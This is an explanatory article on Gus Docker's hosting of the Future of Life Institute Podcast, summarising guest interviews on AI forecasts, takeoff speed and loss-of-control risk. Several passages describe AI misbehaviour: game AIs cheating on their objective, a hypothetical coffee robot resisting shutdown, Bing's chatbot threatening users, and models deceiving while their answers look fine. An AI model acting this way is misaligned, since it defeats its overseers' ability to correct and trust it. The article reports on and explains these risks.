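# Gus Docker and the Future of Life Institute Podcast

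## Who is Gus Docker, and how did the podcast change under him?

Gus Docker hosts and directs the podcast of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, mainly artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Much of its work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. FLI makes grants, runs public campaigns and lobbies governments. It is best known for the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI development. The podcast began in 2015 and by June 2026 had 269 episodes and roughly 310 hours of audio, according to Play Podcasts' *Future of Life Institute Podcast*.

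Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen, according to the profile *Gus Docker* on the Future of Life Institute's podcast site. According to the institute's staff biography, he is also active in Effective Altruism Denmark, the Danish arm of a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways of doing good.

### The Utilitarian Podcast

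Before joining FLI, Docker hosted the Utilitarian Podcast, releasing fourteen episodes between 29 August 2020 and 11 March 2022. He interviewed guests about science and philosophy from the standpoint of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counted impartially. The early guests were mostly academics working on what wellbeing is and why it should matter. They included Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, who bases ethics on the felt quality of experience, Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian, and Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist who studies how a brain can want something without liking it.

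The conversations on Docker's *Utilitarian* were long, though they got shorter. Apple Podcasts lists the lengths of the last six. Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, talked for three and a quarter hours about utopia, consciousness and the computing power of the brain. Krister Bykvist, a philosopher in Stockholm, spent two hours and 42 minutes on moral uncertainty, or how to act when you don't know which moral theory is correct. He and Docker discussed, among other puzzles, whether this leads to an infinite regress, since a person can also be uncertain about the rule for handling uncertainty. Docker called the discussion "nerdy" in his notes and explained unfamiliar terms as they came up.

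Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher in Singapore, proposed world government as a way to prevent human extinction, and Docker asked whether setting one up would be dangerous because it might turn totalitarian. In a 70-minute episode, the economist Bryan Caplan argued for open borders and housing deregulation, and Docker had him estimate how much richer the world could be with the best possible economic policy. The last episode, with the geopolitical analyst Samo Burja, ran 29 minutes and covered the war in Ukraine, about two weeks after the Russian invasion.

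AI was a side topic at first. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, brought it up in the second episode, in October 2020, while discussing possible futures ranging from poetry by the language model GPT-3 to uploaded minds and self-replicating space probes. Simon Rosenqvist discussed consciousness in animals and machines, which bears on whether they matter morally for their own sake. Docker briefly asked Bykvist whether the mathematics of moral uncertainty might help AI safety research. Caplan discussed the risks of AI and engineered pandemics.

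The fullest treatment came in November 2021 with Magnus Vinding, co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering. They disagreed with much of the AI safety world of the time about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to the center's summary, Vinding expects gradual progress distributed across many actors rather than an intelligence explosion, in which one system improves itself faster and faster until it surpasses everyone else.

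Vinding thinks the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a misleading guide to AI. People who expect a sudden takeoff often point out that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet humans run the planet, so a modest further step in intelligence might give an AI the same kind of dominance over us. But a lone human without language, tools or inherited knowledge has little power. Humans gained control of the Earth by pooling what millions of them had learned over generations. If so, an AI smarter than one person would still be far from overpowering humanity, because it would be competing with the whole economy. When the Utilitarian Podcast posted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum, the reading list included an essay by Vinding on the chimpanzee comparison and another giving reasons not to expect an explosion in economic growth.

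A defender of fast takeoff can accept most of this and still disagree. Software can be copied, so a thousand instances of one capable system could share what each learns and build up their own collective much faster than humans built theirs. The disagreement is then about how much such a collective would still depend on slow things outside it, such as chip factories, laboratories and power stations. The speed of a takeoff is also a separate question from its start date, so a gradual takeoff can still begin soon.

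### The handover from Lucas Perry

Lucas Perry hosted the FLI podcast before Docker. Perry's last episode listed in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Future of Life Institute Podcast* is a 4 March 2022 interview with Daniela and Dario Amodei about their AI company, Anthropic. Docker's own show stopped a week later. The list has no further FLI episode until 6 October 2022, when Philip Reiner explains the systems governments use to command their nuclear weapons.

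The Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022), dated 11 November, announced "The FLI Podcast is back!" and directed readers to an interview with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It did not name the new host.

The earliest episode with Docker's name on it is *Brian Toon on nuclear winter, asteroids, volcanoes, and the future of humanity*, dated 13 October 2022. He probably also interviewed Reiner the week before. The evidence is slight but specific. The notes for the Reiner episode give each topic a timestamp in square brackets, to the second, just as Docker had done in his last two Utilitarian episodes.

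Three of the first episodes were about nuclear weapons, which were in the news because of Russian threats. FLI was also running an open letter against escalation at the time. Cotra was then the guest for three weeks in a row, starting on 27 October with an episode on forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two episodes with Robin Hanson followed, and in December there were three with Sandberg, whom Docker had also interviewed two years earlier.

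These interviews use some specialist terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work people can do, though guests disagree about exactly what qualifies. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, and it is a common measure in forecasts. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Mechanistic interpretability researchers hope to help with alignment by studying a neural network's internal parts to work out what it computes. Others want guaranteed-safe AI, where a mathematical proof shows that the system's behaviour stays within a stated specification. Some guests would prefer a pause, meaning a halt to training more capable systems that companies agree to or governments impose.

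### Shorter, then longer again

Docker's first FLI episodes were much shorter than Perry's and came out more than twice as often. The table compares three periods, using dates and lengths from MyPodcastData for the first two and Play Podcasts for the most recent. The lengths in the last column leave out a recorded essay and an interview from another show.

| | Perry, January–June 2021 | Docker, October–December 2022 | Docker, November 2025–June 2026 |
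|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between releases | 18 days | 7 days | 11 days |
| Shortest and longest | 1h 01m to 1h 46m | 41m to 1h 03m | 54m to 2h 03m |
| Median length | 1h 27m | 49m | 1h 12m |
| Usual title | Guest on topic | Guest on topic | Claim or question, then guest |

Docker's episodes were shorter in 2022 partly because he split a guest's material over two or three weeks, with a trailer for the next part at the end, and partly because his introductions were shorter. Perry often spoke for two minutes or more before the first question, while Docker usually asked it within a minute. By 2026 the weekly schedule had loosened and the episodes had grown longer, though most were still shorter than Perry's.

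The podcast had chapters and video before Docker took over. Perry's notes had a list of topics and timestamps, including 32 for one conversation with computer scientist Bart Selman, and by January 2022 they linked to a video version. Docker shortened the notes to a sentence or two and a short list of questions. His episode on nuclear winter with Alan Robock has nine timestamps.

On the Utilitarian Podcast, Docker published full transcripts of selected episodes with funding from a donor, James Evans. The entries the Future of Life Institute added to its podcast feed in April 2026 have a video, an audio player, a summary and chapter headings, but no transcript. They also credit an outside production company.

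The most visible change came in 2025. For more than two years, Docker had followed Perry's practice of putting the guest's name first in episode titles, as in "Nick Allardice on Using AI to Optimize Cash Transfers and Predict Disasters" from December 2024. By April 2025, the subject came first and the guest's name followed in brackets, as in "Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)". Each episode also now opened with a preview. Later titles stated the guest's thesis more directly, such as "Why the AI Race Undermines Safety" and "We're Not Ready for AGI". These titles appeal more to people who have never heard of the guest, but someone who sees only the title could mistake the guest's thesis for the view of Docker or FLI. In most cases, the title is not evidence of what either believes.

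### Who asked the questions

FLI's website doesn't reliably show who conducted an interview. Its author page for Docker lists 2021 conversations with Jaan Tallinn, Roman Yampolskiy, Avi Loeb and others, recorded more than a year before he arrived. Perry was the host then, and listener reviews reprinted in FLI's *Latest Episodes* praise him by name. Most likely, FLI put the current host's name on old episodes when it moved its archive to a new site.

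Other people have presented episodes during Docker's time. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures programme, interviewed Sean Ekins in two special episodes in January 2023 about how his team reversed a drug-discovery algorithm and found that it proposed the nerve agent VX. Guillaume Riesen presented "Imagine A World", eight episodes in September and October 2023 about fictional versions of the year 2045 from an FLI worldbuilding contest. FLI had long run separate series with their own presenters, such as the climate series "Not Cool", hosted by Ariel Conn (Kumar, 2019, *FLI September, 2019 Newsletter*).

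Some interviews are cross-posts, episodes that another podcast made first and FLI then republished on its own feed. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, conducted the ones with these guests:

- Jaan Tallinn, the FLI co-founder, in a special episode of July 2023 on pausing giant AI experiments;
- Flo Crivello, who runs a company that builds AI agents;
- Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who specialises in breaking the defences of AI systems;
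- Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research group FAR.AI;
- Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

Labenz asked the questions in these episodes, so we can't learn from them how Docker would have handled the same guests. At most, they show what FLI thought its audience should hear.

It is harder to tell who conducted the interviews in autumn 2026. FLI gave only a title and a date for *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*, published on 13 October, and for *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, with FLI's own Anthony Aguirre, published on 2 December. It named no interviewer for either, or for the episodes around the first. Docker is the obvious candidate because FLI describes the show as "hosted by Gus Docker" on the podcast's home page, but Javorsky and Labenz also appeared on the show while he was its host. Without a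 recording or a credit, it is safer to leave these episodes unattributed.

### From nuclear winter to AI companions

The podcast continued to cover nuclear weapons after the relaunch. In two episodes in December 2022, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute discussed AI in nuclear weapons systems, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear grantmaking, talked about preventing nuclear war, and the journalist Annie Jacobsen described how such a war would unfold, from the first launch to the collapse that follows. Johannes Ackva, who advises donors on climate at the charity Founders Pledge, discussed how to manage climate change. The political scientist Frank Sauer explained autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. In September 2026, Katrina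 Manson discussed whether people can still control "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, once AI assists with them.

Several guests discussed works meant to explain AI risk to people outside the field. Darren McKee's book "Uncontrollable" introduces superintelligence to general readers. Kristian Rönn's "The Darwinian Trap" is about how competition rewards whatever wins in the short run, even when everyone ends up worse off, and Rönn applies the idea to companies racing to build AI. Peter Slattery presented the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that collects hundreds of risks from earlier lists and sorts them by cause and type. In Suzy Shepherd's short film "Writing Doom", television writers have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season. Two more film episodes appeared in the feed in autumn 2026, including one about Tom Cozens's short film on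 the AI race.

During 2026 the podcast spent more time on a newer subject, how chatbots affect the people who talk to them. In March Zak Stein, who studies child development, argued that human-like AI exploits the attachment system, which bonds children to their carers. Stein said AI companions compete for users' affection, much as social media competed for their attention. Stein was also worried about AI in toys, and about people losing mental skills they no longer practise. In May Michael Toscano made the case for AI policy built around the family, covering sexualised chatbots, self-harm and phones in schools. In June Claire Boine discussed how companion apps can foster dependency through their design and through freemium pricing, where the basic product is free and users pay for more. Boine also found gaps in European and American law. By October the Future of Life Institute had added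 Sherry Turkle on "artificial intimacy" and Meia Chita-Tegmark on how AI is changing human psychology.

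## What does he ask about how soon and how fast AI will advance?

Docker asks forecasters when advanced AI will arrive, then spends more time on reasons they could be wrong. His first interview with Ajeya Cotra has nine minutes on the year and 25 on objections to it. Four topics come up in at least three dated episodes:

- what might hold AI back, with Cotra in October 2022, Tom Davidson in September 2023 and Ben Goertzel in May 2025;
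- whether this AI boom differs from earlier ones, with Robin Hanson in November 2022, Goertzel, and Peter Wildeford in April 2026;
- whether financial markets expect rapid progress, with Hanson, Davidson, and Basil Halperin in September 2025;
- whether better test scores lead to economic change, with Davidson, Goertzel and Wildeford.

The Cotra and Hanson transcripts contain Docker's questions. For the other four guests, the evidence is episode titles and chapter headings, which show the topic but not who brought it up.

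### Ajeya Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Cotra wrote a report on when transformative AI would arrive. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she defined it for Docker as AI that could make the economy grow ten times faster. Annual growth rose from roughly 0.1% before the Industrial Revolution to 1% after it and is now 2 to 3%, so transformative AI would mean growth of 20 to 30%. AI that could do this if sold freely would count, even if its owners kept it for something else, such as military advantage.

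Docker asked how anyone could forecast an event like transformative AI. Cotra began with methods simpler than her own, including a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for events that have never happened. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the chance is never zero. After n years of research without transformative AI, the chance of getting it in the next N years is N / (n + N + 1). After 70 years of research, that gives about 22% for the next 20 years and 50% for the next 70. Docker asked whether this relies on an estimate of how far the field has come. It doesn't, and Cotra compared it to a forecast by someone living in a cave who hears once a year that it hasn't happened yet.

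Her own method, biological anchors, uses more information. It starts with how much computing the human brain does. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated about 10^15 simple calculations a second. Evolution favoured brains that did more with less energy, so Cotra thought engineers would struggle to match the brain's abilities with far less computation. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made forecasts from the same comparison decades earlier, but they imagined people writing the software. Cotra estimated what it would cost to train a brain-sized model with deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, which learn from large numbers of examples. Roughly,

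training compute = calculations per second × seconds of running time per piece of feedback × pieces of feedback needed.

The middle number can change the answer a lot. If a model gets feedback once an hour instead of once a second, training takes 3,600 times as much compute. Cotra then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, to estimate the year when someone could afford the training.

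The report gave a 50% chance that this much computation would be available by 2050. In theory 2050 is a late estimate, because people might find a method that needs less computation before then. Cotra treated it as the midpoint anyway, since earlier forecasts of this kind had put progress too early. "That seems very, very close to the present," Docker said. By then Cotra had moved the date to 2040.

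Programming was the main reason. In 2020 Cotra had put a lot of weight on the idea that a useful AI must pick up new skills as efficiently as a person does, which would take slow and expensive training. Two years later she thought an AI could do most software work just by having seen far more code than any programmer, and code is easy to learn from because tests quickly show whether it works. Such an AI could then speed up AI research. She also expected early products to bring in investment, which she had left out of her original trend lines.

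### His objections, and her answers

As a sanity check, Docker asked Cotra about a survey of about 700 machine learning researchers, run by Katja Grace, that put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2059. Cotra said the respondents hadn't thought very hard. They gave later dates for automating particular jobs, such as machine learning research, than for AI that could do every job. In a recent forecasting contest, researchers' median guess for when AI would reach 50% on two benchmarks was around 2026, but it happened in 2022. Docker suggested that perhaps nobody is an expert, since a professor of machine learning doesn't forecast for a living. Cotra agreed, and said this applied to her own field too.

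Docker then asked whether present techniques were enough for transformative AI. The report had given an 80% probability that training some large model would be enough, although the most demanding versions would need nearly as much computation as evolution. Cotra expected many improvements but no paradigm shift. If transformative AI hadn't arrived in 20 or 30 years, she would think it much more likely that a big new idea was needed.

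Docker next asked how AI could transform science in 20 years when an experiment in the physical world may need years of data and regulatory approval. Cotra said AI would go first to areas with little regulation, such as programming, trading and virtual reality. In drug research, it could pick better candidates even if trials took as long as before. Docker asked whether housing might stay much the same while everything digital advanced quickly. She thought AI would design better robots and that the physical economy would lag by less than ten years. Those robots matter because an economy can't grow by 20 or 30% a year for long on software alone if construction, farming and manufacturing continue at their old pace.

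Training data worried Cotra more. When Docker asked whether developers would run out of it, she said data was one of the few things that could make her forecast badly wrong. But once a training run costs a billion dollars, it makes sense to pay scientists and engineers to write new material. Models can also produce their own data in fields with clear rules, such as chess or theorem proving.

Finally, he asked about a human "secret sauce", perhaps the creativity needed for a new theory in physics. He called this a risky question because it had embarrassed people before. Cotra replied that most economic value comes from small, uncelebrated improvements, and that AI would learn by doing as well as by reading. She guessed that the first transformative systems would still be worse than people at quickly learning something completely new.

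Her example of theorem proving has held up well. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of problems in a language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a second system solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems in July 2024. Physics has no comparable automatic checker.

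### AI that does AI research

Cotra mentioned that AI might speed up its own development, and Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, made this possibility central to his work on takeoff speed. Davidson looks at the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that can do all of them. In 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, an interview on another podcast, he argued that AI at the 20% mark might already do 40 or 50% of the tasks in AI research, so progress would be speeding up before most people had noticed. Reaching 100% could then take only one more year and a model ten times larger.

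If AI does half the tasks in a project instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project takes half as long. If AI does 90% of them, the project takes a tenth as long, and at 99% it takes a hundredth. Most of the speedup therefore comes from automating the last few tasks.

Docker's conversation with Tom Davidson on 8 September 2023 kept returning to bottlenecks. *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* has three chapters on them, including one on chip hardware, which together take up about 24 minutes. Other chapters cover how much AI research AI was already doing, a takeoff in three years, and progress without more compute. Another is titled "Hard to avoid AGI by 2060".

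Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, expects a faster takeoff. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)*, he discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with colleagues. In the scenario, AI advances from being able to replace a company's programmers to superintelligence in about a year, though he said this could happen five times faster or several times slower. Docker asked how research could run at 100 or 250 times its current pace. Kokotajlo explained that the multiplier compares AI with human scientists starting from the same point. His team guessed that people with no additional chips would need 19 years to get from AI that matches the best AI researchers to AI that is far better, and another 95 to reach superintelligence. At 25 times human speed, the first 19 years of work would take about nine months, or less if the multiplier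 keeps rising.

Docker asked whether computing power would be a bottleneck, since companies have to obtain chips and build data centres. Kokotajlo said the estimates already assume no new chips and that the gains come from better algorithms. Docker then asked how we know that algorithms can still improve so much. Kokotajlo pointed to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was small and learned from fairly little data. Cotra had used the brain to estimate how much computation AI would need, while Kokotajlo used it as proof that a modest amount can be enough. The example does prove that such efficiency is possible, but we can't tell from it how long it would take to find. Kokotajlo readily admitted that the 19 and 95 years are guesses.

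Docker also objected that inventions normally take a long time to spread. Kokotajlo replied that companies would use their AI for more research before using it to transform other industries, so the economy would look much as it does today until superintelligence arrived. Docker worried that forecasting month by month "could easily veer off into fantasy land". Kokotajlo said his team had thrown out steps that made no sense, and conceded that every added claim makes the whole story less likely. He said his timelines would lengthen dramatically if progress on long, independent programming tasks levelled off.

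Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kokotajlo's team assumed that each doubling would be 15% easier than the one before, so the doublings in their forecast come faster and faster.

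Docker discussed the same subject with two researchers from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Tamay Besiroglu talked about how much AI could advance by 2030 through larger training runs. Ege Erdil presented a model that links investment in compute to automation and economic growth.

### Robin Hanson and the case for centuries

On 24 November 2022, four weeks after Cotra's first episode, Docker released an interview with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who expected AI to take far longer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Hanson said that excitement about automation had surged roughly every 30 years, each time with forecasts of radical change that didn't come true. Docker suggested that people in the past might have had worse data or thought less clearly. Hanson answered that every group of contrarians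 explains why it is different from the last one. He gave the view that AI will advance quickly better odds than one in a thousand, "although I'm not sure how much more".

Hanson's own forecast assumes that past trends continue. Hardware and algorithms have improved fairly steadily for 70 years, and most improvements help only with particular uses. So he asks how far machines have moved in the past 20 years toward doing nearly everything people do, and how many times that distance remains. If the answer is five, it will take a century. His own estimates came to several centuries. Docker asked whether this was his best guess for AGI, and Hanson said it only described what would happen if nothing broke the trend. Software copies of human brains, for example, could break it by arriving first and making the economy double every month.

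The method depends almost entirely on estimating the remaining distance. Someone who judged in 2022 that language models had covered half the distance in five years would get a very different date from the same arithmetic.

Hanson also thought most work on AI safety was premature, because nobody could have designed good brakes before knowing roughly what a car was. Docker had several objections:

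- Game-playing AI had already found ways to cheat, such as running in circles when its designers wanted it to run far. Hanson said people take less care where little is at stake, so failures in games tell us little about banks or armies.
- Waiting for failures that matter could mean acting too late. Hanson replied that safety measures designed for unfamiliar systems are usually the wrong ones, and that trial and error works better than planning.
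- The world spends so little on AI safety that it might be worth paying for as a hedge. Hanson suggested saving the money for later, and said that public fear and regulation are costs too.

The brakes comparison works best if early failures are survivable, which is the main thing Hanson's opponents dispute.

Hanson said that if a change were approaching, investors would bid up the companies likely to profit from it. Docker said this seemed to be happening already, with heavy investment and very high pay for AI researchers. Hanson thought the dot-com boom of the 1990s had moved technology shares more. When Docker pointed out that markets sometimes miss things, Hanson cited his own study of 900 kinds of jobs in the United States. He found that between 1999 and 2019 automation had not accelerated and the kinds of jobs easiest to automate had not changed. He had also bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok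 that products like GPT-3 would bring in less than a billion dollars over about ten years.

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days after the episode. Sales of language models have since reached many billions of dollars, so Hanson was wrong about the product he chose as a test. The share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has also risen. The company was worth roughly $400 billion when the episode came out, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

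### Markets, bubbles and optimists

Docker had brought up share prices before Hanson did. In *Ajeya Cotra on Thinking Clearly in a Rapidly Changing World*, the last of Cotra's three interviews, he asked whether Google, Meta and Microsoft should be worth more if investors really expected AI to change growth rates. Cotra thought share prices were a good measure but hard to interpret, since a high price can mean large profits soon or modest ones for decades. Davidson's episode had a chapter on whether the market predicts a fast takeoff. The podcast released a whole episode on the question in September 2025, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*, with Basil Halperin.

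Cotra preferred to watch economic growth. She told Docker she expected that within ten years economists would be surprised by several years of growth at 3 or 3.5% instead of 2.5%. She would also check whether Google could do the same work as in 2022 with half the staff. These would only be early signs, since growth of 3.5% is far below the 20 to 30% in her definition of transformative AI.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who heads policy at the AI Policy Network, argued on 29 April 2026 that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (2026) also covers how long businesses take to adopt AI, a delay that could explain why benchmarks improve much faster than productivity. Nathan Labenz, who is also a source of cross-posts, discussed growth, employment and life without jobs with Docker in the Future of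 Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on How AI Will Transform the Economy*. He returned on 5 December 2024 to review progress since GPT-4.

Two guests were more hopeful about where rapid progress would lead. In the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* (2025), Goertzel, who has worked towards AGI for decades, discussed what sets this boom apart, whether the first AGI will be simple, and what obstacles to superintelligence might remain. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, treats safety as a part of progress. He calls this attitude "solutionism", which means taking problems seriously and expecting people to solve them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI* (2023), he and Docker discussed applying it to AI through insurance, subsidies and bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. They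 also discussed how AI differs from other technologies, which matters because people solved most earlier problems after seeing them happen.

### Katja Grace's survey

Docker interviewed Katja Grace on 14 March 2024, after she had repeated the survey he cited to Cotra, this time with about four times as many people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and her colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who, according to Pillay (2024) in TIME, had recently published in top AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been around 2060.

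The inconsistency Cotra had noticed was still there. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The first group's 50% date was 2047, and the second's was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close together, and the gap is a good reason not to rely on either one. The 13-year drop in a single year is more informative, because the team asked the same question both times.

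The first 18 minutes of the 2024 episode *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* cover the surveys, and later sections cover extinction risk, intelligence explosions and sudden jumps in ability. Docker had already asked Cotra whether people who build AI know anything special about its future. This is the main doubt about the surveys' reliability, and it applies to the risk figures too. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, though about 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. One chapter of the interview is about whether "high hopes and dire concerns" go hand in hand. They can, since a person who expects AI to become very powerful has reason for both.

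## What does he ask about controlling or stopping advanced AI?

Docker has interviewed people who expect humanity to lose control of advanced AI, and others who hope to prevent that through research or by stopping the technology altogether. Some questions recur across interviews. Dan Hendrycks (November 2023), Roman Yampolskiy (February 2024) and Liron Shapira (April 2024) discussed why a capable system would act against people. Steve Omohundro (October 2023), Yampolskiy and Holly Elmore (February 2024) discussed how anyone would know that control was failing. Omohundro, Elmore and Nate Soares (September 2025) discussed whether safety research could succeed in time. Elmore, Soares and Andrea Miotti (October 2024) discussed whether governments could agree to stop.

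Transcripts of the interviews with Elmore and Joe Carlsmith contain Docker's own words. For the other guests, the evidence is again summaries and chapter headings.

### Why would an AI act against people?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, sorts catastrophic AI risks into four kinds: people using AI maliciously, companies or armies racing each other, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and rogue AI that nobody can control. The Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has chapters on each. The risks can combine; for example, a company in a race has less time to check its systems.

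Connor Leahy, who led the AI safety company Conjecture, worries most about rogue AI. One chapter of an early interview on the podcast, *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile*, is about whether human misuse is the main worry instead. Leahy has explained his argument step by step on several other shows.

Leahy's argument begins with how companies make AI. Developers search through a vast number of possible settings until a neural network does well in training, rather than writing it line by line. When it later gives a bad answer, no employee can look up the reason. Leahy told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that such networks are more like something "grown". In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, he illustrated his next step, about goals, with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It will stop you from switching it off because it can't fetch coffee when it is off, even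 if it has no consciousness or will to live. Finally, he said in The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025) that he expects a more intelligent species would win if it wanted our resources.

The coffee robot is a simplification, since engineers could also train it to accept being switched off. But if they don't understand what training produced, they will have trouble checking whether the robot would still accept this in a new situation. The argument therefore depends mostly on how little people understand these systems. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), Leahy and Docker spent 22 minutes on how companies grow AI and another 15 on the need for a science of intelligence.

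Magnus Vinding's objection to the claim that the smarter species wins is that humans owe their power to pooled knowledge. Docker and Leahy spent over 12 minutes on chimpanzees in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023). A later chapter, on importing humanity's memes into AIs, points to a possible answer, since a model trained on human writing starts with much of the knowledge people have pooled.

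Leahy was also the guest on 25 November 2026. The episode's title connects an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, with swarms of AI agents acting together.

On 19 April 2024, Shapira defined intelligence as "optimization-power", the ability to steer the world towards some outcome. Under that definition, intelligence doesn't come with any particular goal, so a system could be extremely good at achieving something people would hate. According to Play Podcasts, he and Docker also discussed whether AI can defend us from AI, and the risks of centralising power. The two topics are related because a defensive AI strong enough to stop every rival would itself hold enormous power.

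### Would anyone see it coming?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks catastrophe is almost certain. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* puts his estimate at 99.99% or higher. The title of his book, "AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable", roughly summarizes his argument. He argues that people can't fully explain what a large model does, and they can't predict what a system smarter than themselves will do, since anyone who could would be just as smart. Without explanations or predictions, they can't verify that the system is safe, so they eventually lose control of it.

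His interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable* (2024), has a chapter on using AI to explain AI. This is the natural objection to his first step, although people would then have to trust the AI doing the explaining. The step about prediction is weaker. A poor chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win. Similarly, if we knew a system's goal, we could know a lot about the outcome without knowing how the system would get there.

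Yampolskiy also relies on impossibility results, some of which are solid mathematics. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no single method can tell for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. But engineers only need to judge the one program they are building, and they can design it to be easy to check.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came on to discuss "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)*, his argument also starts from systems that companies grow and can't reliably steer. He thinks that past some threshold, more intelligence brings new kinds of abilities, so a system's good behaviour below the threshold is little evidence of how it will behave above it. He points to computer security,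 where it is hard to keep out an intelligent opponent who has to find only one gap. Engineers normally solve such problems by failing and trying again, but they couldn't do that if the first failure with a superintelligence killed everyone.

The last step directly answers Robin Hanson's case for trial and error. Soares told Clearer Thinking that his warning about deadly superintelligence applies to one built with anything like modern methods and today's understanding, not to every possible one. His case for a ban also doesn't require certainty. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he compared AI development to a plane without landing gear. The crew plans to build some on the way and gives itself an 80% chance of succeeding, and you wouldn't board even if you thought those odds were right.

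Docker's best recorded objection to arguments of this kind is in the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, where he asked why an impressive chatbot should make anyone more afraid without "concrete evidence of dangerousness". Carlsmith answered that a more capable system is also more capable of doing harm. Docker then asked whether, if companies keep releasing better models and no disaster follows, we wouldn't begin to think that capability can grow without the danger growing too.

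Carlsmith said no, because the worry had always been about a later threshold, not these models. This reply could mean that no good news would count against the theory, but he did say what would reassure him. If researchers made great progress in understanding and controlling AI, or refuted the old arguments for concern, he could end up less worried even as capabilities rose. He also counted Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users, as a mild warning. He thought it was play-acting, but it still showed that training can produce a capable mind that its makers don't understand.

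Carlsmith mainly discussed why people accept an argument about AI risk without feeling its force. He had expected for years that the world would suddenly wake up to AI, but he was still surprised at a gut level when it happened. He thinks people should try to take account now of how worried they expect to be later. A consistent person's current estimate of the risk equals the average of the estimates they might hold in future, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can therefore have at most a one in ten chance of ever putting it at 10%, because 0.1 × 10% is already 1%. If they think the next few models are more likely than that to raise their estimate to 10%, their current estimate is too low.

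### Looking inside a network, or proving it safe

Mechanistic interpretability researchers are trying to gain the understanding that Leahy and Soares think is missing. They pick a behaviour and look for the parts of the network that are active when it occurs. Then they guess what those parts calculate, alter them, and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. With good enough tools, they could catch a model deceiving people even when its answers looked fine.

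Neel Nanda was an independent researcher when Docker interviewed him about this. In the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability*, several chapter titles are doubts phrased as questions:

- Does it help us control AI? Finding a dangerous goal inside a model doesn't remove it.
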